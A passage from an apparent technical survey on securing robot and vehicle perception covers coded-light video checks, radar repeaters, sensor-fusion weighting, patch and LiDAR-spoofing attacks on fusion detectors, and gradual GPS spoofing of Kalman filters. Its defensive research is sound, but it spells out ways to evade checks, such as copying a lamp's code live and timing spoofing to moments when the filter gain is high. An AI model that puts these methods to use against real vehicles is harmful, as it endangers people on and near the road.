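A repeater is more dangerous to a radar than to a pulsed LiDAR, because it can make an object look nearer as well as farther away. Raising the frequency of the copied chirp by 2 megahertz reduces the frequency difference that the radar measures and brings the false object 10 metres closer. The radar can expose this by varying the slope of its chirps at random. If the next chirp rises more slowly, at 20 megahertz per microsecond, the same shift moves the false object by 15 metres, so it jumps between chirps while real objects stay where they are.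 To avoid the jump, the attacker has to measure the slope and correct the shift before the chirp ends. A chirp typically lasts tens of microseconds, which leaves far more time to react than the few hundred nanoseconds of a LiDAR measurement.

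## Using coded light to test what a camera sees

An ordinary camera emits nothing, so a lamp has to supply the code. The lamp can be mounted next to the robot's camera or on the ceiling of the room where the robot works. Its brightness follows a secret sequence, and software checks whether the camera's images vary in step with it. This takes much longer than checking a LiDAR pulse, because a camera collects light for milliseconds per frame and the software may need hundreds of frames to detect a faint code. An attacker therefore has far more time to copy the code.

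### Recovering an image lit by one lamp

Suppose the lamp gets slightly brighter or dimmer in each frame. The code c_t is +1 if it is brighter in frame t and −1 if it is dimmer. The brightness of one image region is then

y_t = b + c_t r + n_t,

where b is the steady light from all sources, r is how much the lamp's variation changes the region's brightness, and n_t is noise. To estimate r, software multiplies each measurement by its code value, adds the results and divides by the sum of the squared code values:

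r̂ = Σ c_t y_t / Σ c_t²

If the code contains as many +1s as −1s, the steady light cancels out. For example, if b = 100, r = 10 and the code is +1, −1, −1, +1, then without noise the camera measures 110, 90, 90 and 110. The sum is 110 − 90 − 90 + 110 = 40, so r̂ is 40/4 = 10. If someone points a steady spotlight at the region, adding 50 to every frame, the sum is still 40.

Repeating this for every pixel gives a picture of the scene as that lamp alone would light it. Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025) call this picture a code image in *Noise-Coded Illumination*. If a room has several coded lamps with uncorrelated codes, software can recover a separate code image for each lamp.

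In *Image analysis using modulated light sources*, Xiao, DiCarlo and colleagues measured how well steady light cancels out in practice. They varied blue LEDs once a second while a projector added steady light 3 to 25 times as strong as the LEDs' light. The LEDs made the brightness of a white patch swing by 14 levels. The estimate of the LEDs' contribution, made from eight frames, stayed roughly constant as the projector got brighter, with a standard error of 0.6 levels.

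### What the code exposes

A replayed video carries an old code, so its correlation with the current one is close to zero. If the defender has stored the code, software can also date the footage by searching for the stretch of code that fits best. Michael and colleagues did this with a doctored television interview and showed that the answers came from footage recorded before the questions.

An object that an attacker pastes into live video usually appears black in the code image, because its pixels do not vary with the lamp. Michael and colleagues added a stuffed toy to video of a conference room with two coded lights. The toy reflected neither code and cast no shadow in either code image. Dark or shaded objects also look black, so the suspicious regions are those that look well lit in the ordinary image but black in the code image.

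Coded light can also expose some attacks on the scene itself. *Projecting Trouble* (2018) and *Optical Adversarial Attack* describe ways to fool image classifiers by projecting light onto real objects. A projected pattern that does not vary with the code is part of b in the formula, so it does not appear in the code image. A robot could run its detection model on both images and treat a road sign as suspect if it appears only in the ordinary one.

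The robot could also map the light that does not come from its lamp. Dividing an image of that light by the code image cancels the colours of the surfaces and leaves the pattern of the light, in which a projected sign would show up as a sign-shaped patch. Xiao, DiCarlo and colleagues used this method to separate a shadow from the markings on a patterned surface, though it was inaccurate where the surface was very dark.

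Traffic lights, brake lights and screens also produce their own light, so they vanish from the code image. A robot therefore cannot ignore everything that fails the test. A projection strong enough to saturate the camera's pixels would erase the lamp's variation, so the software should treat that region as unknown.

### Why a printed patch passes

A printed patch reflects the lamp's light like any other surface. If the ink reflects a fraction g of the light that the bare surface would, both b and r are multiplied by g. The patch's pattern therefore appears in the code image too, where it can mislead the detection model as it does in the ordinary image.

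The same arithmetic helps an attacker who controls the video feed. Multiplying each live pixel by a fixed factor preserves the lamp's variation, so the result looks like a real surface of a different colour. Michael and colleagues found this kind of edit especially difficult to detect. An attacker could use it to make an adversarial patch appear on a wall without going near it. The method cannot make a flat wall look like a solid object, because the object's shape and shadows would have to look right under the lamp.

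The conclusions about projectors and printed patches follow from the formula, not from experiments with either. The conclusion about projectors holds only if the attacker's light does not follow the code.

### Copying the lamp

Anyone in the room can measure the lamp's brightness as it changes, so an attacker could connect a light sensor to a projector and make the projected pattern brighten and dim with the lamp. If the camera's exposure lasts 10 milliseconds and the attacker's circuit reacts in 0.1 milliseconds, the pattern follows the code for 99% of the exposure and appears in the code image. A projector that needs 16 milliseconds to update its picture would be too slow, but the attacker could dim the projector's light source directly.

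A camera cannot detect a copied signal by its delay, as a LiDAR can, because light travels 3,000 kilometres during a 10-millisecond exposure. A lamp's code is therefore secret only until the lamp uses it. The code protects well against earlier recordings and projectors that run independently, but poorly against an attacker who copies it live.

Several lamps in different places would make copying harder, because a real box looks different under each lamp, with shadows on different sides. An attacker would have to reproduce all of those differences, and a projector that only followed the room's total brightness would fail to do so. Michael and colleagues similarly argue that someone faking a video, even if they know the codes, must fake the lighting from every coded lamp, which is harder than faking one image.

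### How many frames a test needs

Averaging N frames reduces the random error of r̂ to σ/√N, where σ is the noise in one frame. For r to be k times as large as that error, the test needs

N = (kσ/r)² frames.

Suppose the noise in one region is 5% of its brightness per frame, and the lamp changes the brightness by 1%. A four-sigma detection, where the signal is four times its random error, takes (4 × 5/1)² = 400 frames, or 13 seconds at 30 frames a second. If the lamp changes the brightness by 10%, four frames are enough.

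Four frames are too few for security, however. Only six sequences of four values have two +1s and two −1s, so an attacker's guess would be right one time in six. Twenty frames take two thirds of a second and allow 184,756 balanced sequences.

With a four-sigma signal and a threshold halfway, at two sigma, normally distributed noise still makes about 2.3% of genuine regions fail and 2.3% of uncoded ones pass. A robot that checks 100 genuine regions would therefore raise about two false alarms per test. It can reduce them by using more frames or larger regions. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, averaging four times as many pixels halves the noise, so the robot needs only a quarter as many frames for the same error rate.

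### Distance and sunlight

Light from a small lamp spreads out, so a surface twice as far away receives a quarter as much of it. So if other lights provide most of the brightness, doubling the distance requires 16 times as many frames. The table continues the example for a lamp on the robot that changes the brightness by 10% at 2 metres.

| Distance from lamp | Change in brightness | Frames for four sigma | Time at 30 frames a second |
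|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 10% | 4 | 0.13 seconds |
| 4 m | 2.5% | 64 | 2.1 seconds |
| 8 m | 0.63% | 1,024 | 34 seconds |
| 16 m | 0.16% | 16,384 | 9 minutes |

The real decline is steeper for an object of fixed size, because the object also fills fewer pixels as it gets farther away. Ceiling lamps avoid part of the problem because their distance from the scene does not depend on the robot's position.

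Sunlight has a similar effect. Suppose it makes a scene ten times as bright, and the camera cuts its exposure time to a tenth to compensate. The image has the same brightness and 5% noise as before, but the lamp's 1% variation shrinks to 0.1%. The test now needs 40,000 frames, or 22 minutes. A lamp that concentrated its light into short flashes during each exposure could recover much of the loss.

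In an outdoor test by Michael and colleagues, sunlight was too strong for them to match the whole video to the code. They succeeded after giving more weight to shaded regions and surfaces facing away from the sun. That is enough to show when someone recorded a video, but a robot may need to check an object in full sun.

### Flicker, exposure and motion

A faster camera does not necessarily shorten the test. At 120 frames a second instead of 30, each frame collects a quarter of the light. If most of the noise comes from the random arrival of light, it doubles relative to the brightness, so the test needs four times as many frames and still takes 13 seconds. Xiao, DiCarlo and colleagues found a similar trade-off: within a fixed measuring time, taking more but shorter exposures made their estimates worse. A fast camera does allow a code that changes too quickly for people to notice.

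If a code is slow enough for a camera with an ordinary frame rate to record, people can see the flicker when it is strong enough. Michael and colleagues kept their code between 2 and 9 hertz. A camera that records 24 frames a second cannot correctly capture variations above 12 hertz, and its automatic exposure may compensate for very slow ones, weakening the code. Flicker at these low frequencies can be unpleasant and can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. A 10% variation would be easier to justify in a closed work cell than in a room full of people.

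Many other lamps on a 50-hertz supply flicker 100 times a second, which a camera at 24 frames a second can record as a 4-hertz variation, in the middle of the code's range. An exposure of exactly 10 or 20 milliseconds avoids this because it covers whole cycles of the flicker. The code should also not change during an exposure, which is easy to arrange when the robot controls both the lamp and the camera.

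Motion is harder to deal with because it can change a pixel's brightness much more than the code does. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 13 metres during the 400-frame test, so a pixel that shows a wall at the start may show a door by the end. Michael and colleagues align the frames of handheld video before the analysis and filter out large, sudden changes in each pixel, but they say the method is still limited by constant motion that software cannot track or stabilise.

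### Random codes on a screen

An older approach is to put a screen in the camera's view and check that the video shows what the screen is displaying. Valente and Cárdenas tested this in 2015 in *Using Visual Challenges to Verify the Integrity of Security Cameras*. They displayed random strings of 50 to 300 characters, as text or as QR codes, and changed the string every three seconds. A lamp that only switched on and off would not have worked, because an attacker could save one frame of each state and replay whichever was needed.

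After image processing, software decoded 90 to 100% of the QR codes, depending on the length of the string, and read about 89 to 93% of the text correctly. Text still gave better protection, because a genuine string was always close to the correct one, whereas a replayed string was about 96% wrong. The alarm therefore went off at the first replayed frame.

A readable QR code from old footage also triggered the alarm immediately. But genuine codes occasionally failed to decode, so the system had to tolerate a few failures in a row. An attacker could exploit this by sending frames with unreadable codes for about nine seconds before having to stop. Valente and Cárdenas estimate that changing the code every second and lowering the alarm threshold would reduce this window to two seconds.

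A more capable attacker could cut the current code out of the live video and paste it onto an old frame. Valente and Cárdenas exposed one such forgery with a tool that looks for differences in image compression, but this was only a proof of concept. A follow-up article, *Improving the Security of Visual Challenges*, proposes new algorithms against attackers who copy the code, and reports that the system withstood attackers who tried to defeat forensic tools.

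Checking the screen also reveals little about the rest of the picture. An attacker who edits only other parts of the live video, or who puts a printed patch or a projected sign in front of the camera, will pass the basic test.

### Light that carries a message

Some early checks for fake video calls varied the light from the caller's screen and tested whether the face changed with it. *Active Light Modulation to Counter Manipulation of Speech Visual Content* (Schwartz, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses light differently, to protect recordings of speeches. Its system, Spotlight, films the speaker with its own camera and summarises their identity and facial movements in two 150-bit codes. It projects this summary onto a nearby surface as faint flicker, with a cryptographic tag that an attacker cannot forge without the secret key. Anyone's recording of the speech therefore contains a description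 of the speaker's facial movements.

Schwartz and colleagues recorded 20 people and made more than 2,000 fake videos with five deepfake models. Spotlight detected the fakes with an AUROC of at least 0.99 for each model, and most of its errors were genuine videos that it flagged as fake. The AUROC was only 0.72 when edits changed just 10 to 20% of a 4.5-second window. Software could read the projected data without errors from up to 3.5 metres away and in light of up to about 4,000 lux, which is roughly 20 times the level of a typical room, but direct sunlight can exceed 100,000 lux.

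Spotlight would be too slow for most robots. It transmits the summary of each 4.5-second window during the next window, so the data needed to check a given moment can take up to nine seconds to arrive in full. Checking a 30-second video then took a laptop 86 seconds on average, although a graphics processor could speed this up. Spotlight also checks only the speaker's face, and its threat model excludes attackers who shine their own light on the scene.

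*Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (Kawachi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make the flicker less visible. The lamp switches between two mixtures of coloured LEDs that look like the same white to people but slightly different to a camera. In a test, 15 viewers reported flicker in 9% of trials when the lamp was switching, 3% when it was steady, and 99% when the light instead changed in brightness by 3%.

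The lamp sends 15 bits a second. Two phones and a Nikon camera each received 6,400 bits without an error, and further tests with different scenes, viewing angles and lamp distances also produced no errors. If errors are independent, zero errors in 6,400 bits means the true error rate is probably below about 0.05%. But the tests used still objects in a small light box, with the lamp less than a metre away.

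The receiver also averages the signal over the whole image, which makes it reliable but means an attacker could replace part of the picture without destroying the message. For a robot, Kawachi and colleagues' lamp would be more useful if its barely visible light carried a code that software checked region by region. The message would also have to change unpredictably, because a recording of a fixed message would still pass the check when replayed.

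### From fixed cameras to a moving robot

Michael and colleagues tested their method in nine real scenes, including a lecture hall, a television interview and a public event where more than 100 people did not notice the coded light. In most experiments they analysed 15 seconds of video at a time (450 frames at 30 frames a second). They report that attackers who know about the method and try to estimate the code tended to leave detectable traces. They intend the results for a human analyst who can judge a dark patch by comparing it with its surroundings, which a robot would need to do automatically.

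These tests all used fixed or handheld cameras. They are good evidence that coded light can expose replayed or edited video, but much weaker evidence that a robot could use it while driving or flying. A moving robot has to match each surface across frames while the view, the lamp's angle and the background light change. It could use measurements of its own motion to align the images, but alignment errors at the edges of objects might look like a missing light code. The robot also has to finish the test before it acts.

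A fixed camera above a workbench is a much easier case because the lamp can be a metre or two away, the operator can control the other lights, and much of the scene stays still. A convincing trial would still have to include both replayed video and a projector that copies the lamp, and report the detection and false alarm rates achieved within the time the robot has to decide. The robot should also be moving during the trial, because a moving arm changes the shadows and reflections in the camera's view.

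## Fusing sensors so that one forged reading does not decide

Coded signals cannot expose a printed patch or a specially shaped box. A second sensor can help, because an attack on one sensor often leaves the others with correct data. Most robots already combine several sensors, but their designers usually chose the method of combining readings to make measurements more accurate. Such a method can give an attacker who forges the most accurate sensor's readings almost full control of the result.

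### Precision weighting

Suppose several sensors measure the distance to the same obstacle. A standard way to combine their readings is precision weighting, which multiplies each reading z_i by the inverse square of its normal error σ_i:

x̂ = Σ (z_i / σ_i²) / Σ (1 / σ_i²)

Suppose fusion weights each reading by one over the square of the sensor's normal error. A camera with an error of 1 metre puts an obstacle at 20 metres, and its weight is 1. A forged LiDAR reading puts the obstacle at 30 metres, and because the LiDAR's normal error is 0.1 metres, its weight is 100. The fused distance is (20 + 100 × 30)/101, or 29.9 metres, so a robot that needs 25 metres to stop would brake too late.

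Precision weighting gives the most accurate weighted average when the readings are genuine and their errors are independent. The fused value then has an error of 1/√101, or about 0.1 metres. But this figure depends only on the sensors' normal errors, so the software still reports an accuracy of 0.1 metres when the two readings are 10 metres apart. A cross-sensor check would raise an alarm at that gap, because genuine readings would typically differ by about 1 metre.

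The weights also determine how much a forged reading from each sensor changes the fused distance. Shifting the LiDAR reading by 10 metres moves the fused distance by 9.9 metres, while shifting the camera reading by the same amount moves it by 0.1 metres.

Weighting the sensors equally would not solve the problem. The fused distance would be 25 metres, where neither sensor detects anything, and the error on genuine readings would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 metres.

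A third sensor lets the robot use the median reading instead of a weighted average. Suppose a radar with an error of 0.5 metres puts the obstacle at 20.5 metres. Precision weighting still gives 29.5 metres, but the median of the three readings is 20.5. An attacker who controls one sensor can't push the median outside the range of the two genuine readings. In normal use, however, the median is less accurate. If the errors are normally distributed, its typical error is 0.28 metres, compared with 0.10 for precision weighting.

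Voting also requires that a single attack not reach several sensors. Motion sensors of different types usually resonate at different frequencies, as Xiao and colleagues note, so a single tone is unlikely to disturb them all. Pixhawk, a family of drone flight controllers, uses several motion sensors with different resonances for this reason. But interference that travels through shared wiring can reach every sensor at once. Adding sensors also requires changing a drone's circuit board and control software, so Xiao and colleagues suggest building several sensing elements with different resonances into one accelerometer.

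### Four places to join the data

A designer can combine sensor data at several points between the raw signals and the final list of objects. Combining it early lets the software use more detail, but makes forged data harder to remove later.

Some detectors fuse raw sensor data, either by attaching image information to each LiDAR point or by turning image pixels into extra 3D points and adding them to the point cloud. A forged LiDAR point then gets the colour and texture of whatever the camera sees in that direction. If an attacker forges a car on an empty road, its points will have the texture of asphalt. These detectors have no separate check for such a mismatch, so their neural networks would have to learn to reject it. Ordinary training data contains few examples to learn from, because genuine sensors rarely disagree so badly.

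**Learned features.** Most recent detectors process the image and the point cloud in separate networks and then join the results. These results are called features, and are numbers that describe each part of the scene. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, use a small example to show what a forged feature does. Each fused feature c_i is a weighted sum of image features a_j and LiDAR features b_k:

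c_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j + Σ_k v_ik b_k

If a patch changes one image feature a_1 by Δ, every fused feature changes by w_i1 Δ. The genuine LiDAR features are still in the sum, and they can outweigh the forged change if their contribution is large enough. A small camera weight reduces the shift but does not cap it. With a weight of 0.2, a patch that changes the feature by 1 shifts the sum by 0.2, but one that changes it by 10 shifts the sum by 2. The designer would have to limit the size of Δ as well as the weight.

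**Finished detections.** Each sensor can have its own detector, with the software matching the resulting boxes. Khan and colleagues describe a common rule, which projects the LiDAR box onto the image and accepts a match if

IoU = (area of overlap) / (area covered by either box) > τ.

The forgery stays inside one detector until this step, so it can be checked against the other detector's output. The result depends on how the car treats a box that only one detector reports. If the car reacts to a box from either detector, hiding an object from one sensor fails, but inventing an object for one sensor succeeds. If the car reacts only when both detectors report the box, the reverse is true.

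A car with three detectors could require two to agree before it reacts. Suppose each detector misses 5% of real objects, independently of the others. The two-out-of-three rule then misses 0.7% of objects in normal use. If an attacker hides an object from one sensor, both of the others must detect it, and the miss rate rises to 9.8%. A car that reacted to any single detection would miss only 0.25% under the same attack, but it would also brake for every object an attacker forged in one sensor.

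Some fusion designs use one sensor to choose where to search the data from the others. For example, a camera detector finds a car in the image, and the software then searches for LiDAR points only in the wedge of space behind those pixels. This saves computing power, but if a patch hides the car from the camera detector, the software never examines the car's LiDAR points, however clear they are. A false detection does less harm, because the wedge may contain no suitable points. Proposing regions from each sensor separately removes this dependence on the camera, but it takes more computing and produces more false candidates.

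The term "early fusion" can be confusing because Khan and colleagues use it for joining raw or low-level data, while Cheng and colleagues also use it for joining learned features.

### Evidence that fusion helps

Fusion makes many attacks harder. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared camera-LiDAR networks with single-sensor ones at finding objects in images. The fusion networks were usually more accurate and more resistant to attacks on one source. Without special training, early fusion resisted attacks better than late fusion.

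Results for natural faults are similar. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on corrupted data from KITTI (11 detectors), nuScenes (10) and Waymo (3). Camera-LiDAR models coped better with faults such as snow and sensor noise. These results probably overstate the protection against an attacker who searches for a network's weakest point, because natural faults are not chosen to exploit it.

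*Unity is Strength?* (2024) tested more realistic attacks, modelling their effects on physical sensors instead of using only generic noise. The benchmark applied five types of attack on LiDARs and six on cameras to seven fusion models and five single-sensor models, to find out whether fusion helps and how much the architecture matters. Zhang and colleagues conclude from benchmark results that fusion improves resistance to single-sensor attacks, but that an attacker who adapts to the fusion can still corrupt the result.

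The same survey found that, of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had evaluated only 4 against a system with sensor fusion. The success rates of the other 55 are therefore poor evidence of what those attacks would do to a robot that fuses its sensors. Some would probably fail, because an object that disappears from the point cloud may still be visible in the camera image.

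Camera-radar fusion has received even less scrutiny. In *Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues note that most such methods have been evaluated only under normal driving conditions. They tested five of them against black-box attacks.

### Attacking a fused detector through its camera

Cheng and colleagues attacked the camera because a printed patch is cheaper and easier to use than equipment for forging laser pulses. This made the attack harder, because LiDAR contributes more to 3D detection. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) had earlier attacked an older fusion model through its images, mainly with digital changes. Cheng and colleagues attacked six newer models with printable patches.

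The researchers used nuScenes data to test six models: TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR, PointAugmenting and two systems called BEVFusion, one from MIT and one from Peking University (PKU). In each test, they changed the images and left the LiDAR data untouched. They assumed a white-box attacker who knew the whole model and had recorded the scene in advance.

In one experiment, researchers placed a 2 by 2.5 metre patch on the road, 7 metres in front of a stationary car. Mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell from 0.824 to 0.353 for BEVFusion-PKU and from 0.886 to 0.553 for BEVFusion-MIT. Pedestrian detection was among the worst affected. The scores of the other four fusion models barely changed.

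A second experiment put a 1 by 1 metre patch on the back of a vehicle ahead, covering about a ninth of its rear. The attack worked on all six models. The vehicle's average confidence score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the team's threshold of 0.3 for a valid detection. Detection of other objects hardly changed, so a check on overall performance would have missed the attack. With BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, the vehicle's score fell from 0.955 to 0.095. Fusion reduced the relative loss from 90% to 79%, which was not enough to keep the vehicle detected.

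Distance limited both attacks. On BEVFusion-PKU, a larger road patch worked well up to about 9 metres and had almost no effect at 10 metres. In simulation, a half-metre-square patch on a vehicle cut DeepInteraction's score by 79% at 5 metres but only 4% at 15 metres, where a 1-metre-square patch still cut it by 78%. A car following closely in slow traffic is therefore more exposed to small patches than one that keeps a long gap.

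The practical evidence is less complete. For the physical test, the team printed a road patch, photographed it with three volunteers standing nearby, and inserted the photographs into 30 nuScenes frames, keeping the original LiDAR scans, which had pedestrians in similar positions. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed, but nobody drove a car towards it. The digital tests also used only two short driving clips. The team designed the patch on the first half of each clip and tested it on the second.

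Cheng and colleagues attacked models that fuse raw data or features, so their results do not apply directly to every vehicle. At the time, the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware instead fused the detections already made from each sensor's data. For the kind of models attacked, the study is strong evidence that clean LiDAR data does not reliably correct for a forged image.

### Attacking a fused detector through its LiDAR

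An attacker can also change only the point cloud. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2024) added a limited number of points above a car, and the fusion model stopped detecting it even though the car was still in the camera image.

Fusing finished detections has a different weakness because cameras measure depth poorly. Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) placed false LiDAR points in a region of space that projects onto the same image pixels as a real object. The camera then seems to confirm the forged position because it detects an object in that direction.

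Suppose a real car is 20 metres away and the attacker forges one of the same size at 30 metres. In the image, the false car is two thirds as wide and as high as the real one. If its box lies entirely within the real car's box, the IoU is 4/9, or 0.44, which passes a matching threshold of 0.4. A false vehicle one and a half times as wide and high as the real car would fill the same pixels and match perfectly. The software would then probably take the distance from the LiDAR, which measures distance better than the camera.

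Cheng and colleagues attribute the attack's success against Apollo to the higher weight that Apollo gave to LiDAR. A higher camera weight would reduce this risk but make camera attacks more effective. A radar could settle disagreements between the two sensors, because it measures distance directly.

### Taking over a fused position

Robots also fuse sensors to work out where they are. A Kalman filter does this by predicting the position, usually from inertial sensors, and correcting the prediction with each new measurement. The correction depends on a weight called the gain:

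K = P / (P + R)

where P is the squared error expected in the prediction and R is the squared error expected in the measurement. The gain changes as the robot moves, and this can make a normally harmless sensor dominant.

Suppose an attacker shifts a car's satellite position reading by 2 metres, and the receiver's normal error is 1 metre. On a road with good LiDAR landmarks, the predicted position has an error of 0.1 metres. The gain, which is the weight given to the satellite reading, is then 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, so one false reading moves the estimate by 2 centimetres. Where LiDAR matching works badly and inertial drift has raised the error to 1 metre, the gain is 50% and the same reading moves the estimate by 1 metre. That is more than the 0.85 metres on each side of a 1.8-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane.

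Shen and colleagues exploited this effect in an attack called FusionRipper. The system they attacked combined satellite positioning, LiDAR and inertial sensors, as many self-driving cars do. According to Xiao and colleagues, satellite readings became dominant when both other sources were highly uncertain, and spoofing could then take over the fused position. Zhang and colleagues report that the resulting drift was large enough to take a vehicle off the road.

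The attacker begins with a small error and increases it gradually. Once the estimate has moved, the filter makes its next prediction from the wrong position. If the filter discards measurements that are far from its prediction, it may then reject a correct LiDAR position as an outlier and leave the forged error uncorrected.

The attack still has practical limits, because the attacker has to follow the victim or stay within range, maintain the false signal, and have a period when the other sensors are weak. Zhang and colleagues regard continuous spoofing as the main difficulty. Satellite spoofing is also imprecise, which makes a subtle first step hard to control.

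A designer could limit the gain of the satellite receiver, for example to 10%. In the example above, one false reading would then move the estimate by 20 centimetres instead of 1 metre. But if the attacker kept up the shift and no other sensor corrected the estimate, it would move more than halfway to the false position after seven readings. The limit gives a check more time to work but doesn't stop the takeover. It also slows the correction of genuine drift by the same amount.

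The problem also affects devices other than cars. Xiao and colleagues describe work by Nashimoto and colleagues on systems that estimate a device's tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. Spoofing only the sensor that dominated the fusion was enough to change the estimate.

### Finding the dominant sensor

Software running a Kalman filter can record how much weight each sensor receives. Designers should check each sensor's highest weight as well as its average, because an attacker may be able to wait until the weight is high. A satellite receiver that has 1% of the weight on most roads but 50% near the end of a long tunnel is a serious risk there.

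No single weight in a neural network shows how much it relies on each sensor, so engineers can train or run it with one sensor missing and compare the results, a test called ablation. The table shows ablation figures collected by Cheng and colleagues and the results of their patch on a vehicle. A dash means the study gives no figure.

| Model | mAP, camera only | mAP, LiDAR only | mAP, both | Vehicle's score without and with patch |
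|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.333 | 0.576 | 0.664 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.227 | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| TransFusion | – | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | – | 0.692 | 0.699 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.362 | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.894 → 0.189 |

Ablation measures how much a sensor helps when it is right, which can be very different from how much harm it does when it is wrong. LiDAR contributes most in the ablation test, and DeepInteraction gains only 0.007 from its cameras, yet a patch that only the cameras could see reduced the vehicle's score by 83%. Testing with random noise has the same limitation. When Cheng and colleagues scrambled pixels or LiDAR points at random, the LiDAR changes did much more damage, which wrongly suggests that the camera is a poor target.

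Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* that the fusion methods of the time failed when the LiDAR malfunctioned, even when the camera still worked. Together with the patch attacks, this result shows that one network can depend too much on LiDAR and still be open to attack through its camera.

A better test searches for the most harmful input to each sensor in turn while the others receive genuine data. Cheng and colleagues did this by optimising a disturbance over the whole image and penalising the area it used. This produced a map of the places where the model was most sensitive. Each map took about 1.2 hours on one graphics card, and they averaged the results over ten scenes to classify a model. That is a modest amount of computing for a manufacturer, though an engineer would need to repeat the test after retraining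 the model.

The maps also showed that a model's sensitive areas depended on its image network. Both BEVFusion models used a Swin Transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, and were sensitive across the whole scene, including the road. Models with ResNet, which works more locally, were sensitive mainly on the objects. When the team retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend ResNet. It would probably help against patches on the road, but not against patches on a vehicle, which worked just as well on the ResNet models.

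Engineers can also test the system with contradictory inputs, such as an image of a car paired with a LiDAR scan of the same road when it was empty. The output shows which sensor the system follows. They should also try an image of the empty road with a scan that includes the car, because a model may report an object when either sensor detects it or only when both do. They need more than one test because the results can differ between detecting and tracking objects, and between day and night.

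Sensor timing and alignment need their own tests. In *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that small errors in synchronisation or calibration could make fusion systems fail, and that tight coupling let one sensor's errors bring down the whole system. An attacker may be able to exploit the sensitivity to timing without inventing any data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists DejaVu, a 2025 attack that misaligns the sensors' data in time. A simple timing test is to delay each sensor in turn by one frame and measure how much performance drops.

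### Training with one corrupted source

A fusion network can learn to cope with a bad sensor if its training includes one. The simplest method removes one sensor's data from some of the training examples. Adversarial training computes a harmful disturbance for each example and teaches the network to give the correct answer despite it.

Training a fusion network to handle missing sensors helps when a sensor breaks down. *Progressive Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* describes ProFusion3D, a network evaluated in 2024 on nuScenes with one sensor unavailable. After robustness training, it scored 0.9 percentage points higher than BEVFusion when the camera was missing and 0.7 points higher than CMT, another fusion model, when the LiDAR was missing. These gains are small, and forgery is a harder problem because software can easily detect a missing sensor, whereas a forged one continues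 to deliver plausible data.

Adversarial training deals with forged data more directly, but it can backfire. Wang and colleagues found that training against attacks on one sensor often made the network less robust, and also weakened it against attacks on the other sensor. A likely reason is that a network trained to rely less on its camera relies more on its LiDAR, which then becomes the better target. Restricting the attacks used in training reduced these side effects and made the training more effective. Anyone who reports that such training protects the camera should therefore also retest the LiDAR.

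A system with more sensors still needs this training. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* describes tests with three sources on three tasks: recognising actions, detecting objects in KITTI and judging the sentiment of recorded speech. Standard fusion was vulnerable to one corrupted source even when the two clean sources contained enough information for the right answer. Adversarial training of a whole fusion system may be impractical, according to the same paper. Each training step has to compute an attack first, so an attack that takes ten passes through the network makes training require roughly ten times as much computation.

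Robust training can also reduce accuracy on clean data, because the network learns to rely less on information that an attacker might forge. The ablation figures give a rough idea of how large the loss could be. Ignoring the camera would lower mAP by between 0.007 and 0.088, depending on the model, while ignoring LiDAR would lower it by between 0.29 and 0.45 in the three models with camera-only figures. A car could therefore often rely less on its camera all the time without losing much accuracy, but it should rely less on its LiDAR only when there is evidence of a fault or an attack.

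## Comparing sensors to detect disagreement

A cross-sensor check raises an alarm when one sensor reads 20 metres and another reads 30, whereas precision weighting would merge the two readings into one distance. The check is also called a residual test, because a residual is the difference between a measurement and its predicted value.

### How to run the check

Before comparing the two readings, the software has to account for any difference in when they were taken. If a car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second and the camera image is 50 milliseconds older than the LiDAR scan, the true distance changes by 1 metre between the two readings. The software can correct the older reading using the car's speed.

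The software then converts both readings to the same coordinates. A LiDAR mounted 1 metre behind the camera measures an extra metre to objects directly ahead, so the software has to correct for that offset, as well as for the angle between the two sensors.

Next, it predicts what the second sensor should measure if the first is right. To compare a LiDAR box with a camera image, for example, it projects the corners of the box onto the image. On a robot arm, it uses the joint angles to predict where the gripper should appear.

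Finally, the software divides the difference between the two values by its expected error and compares the result with a threshold. For two distances z₁ and z₂ with independent errors σ₁ and σ₂, the score is

d = |z₁ − z₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose the camera's error has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the LiDAR's has one of 0.1 metres. The difference between their readings then has a standard deviation of 1.005 metres, so readings of 20 and 30 metres are about 10 standard deviations apart. If the errors are normally distributed, genuine readings differ by more than 3.29 standard deviations only 0.1% of the time. A threshold of 3.29 standard deviations therefore catches this forgery easily, but it misses any forgery that keeps the measured difference under 3.3 metres.

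When the sensors measure several quantities, the score becomes

g = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

where r lists the differences and S, their covariance matrix, describes how large they normally are and how they vary together. If the errors are independent, g is the sum of the squared scores. Suppose a camera locates a car to within 1 metre in depth and 0.1 metres sideways, and the LiDAR's error is negligible. A 2-metre difference in depth adds 4 to g, and the same difference sideways adds 400. The 0.1% threshold for two quantities is 13.8, so the check accepts the error in depth and rejects the one to the side.

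A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong. The robot needs a third sensor or its own recent history to decide.

### Innocent causes of disagreement

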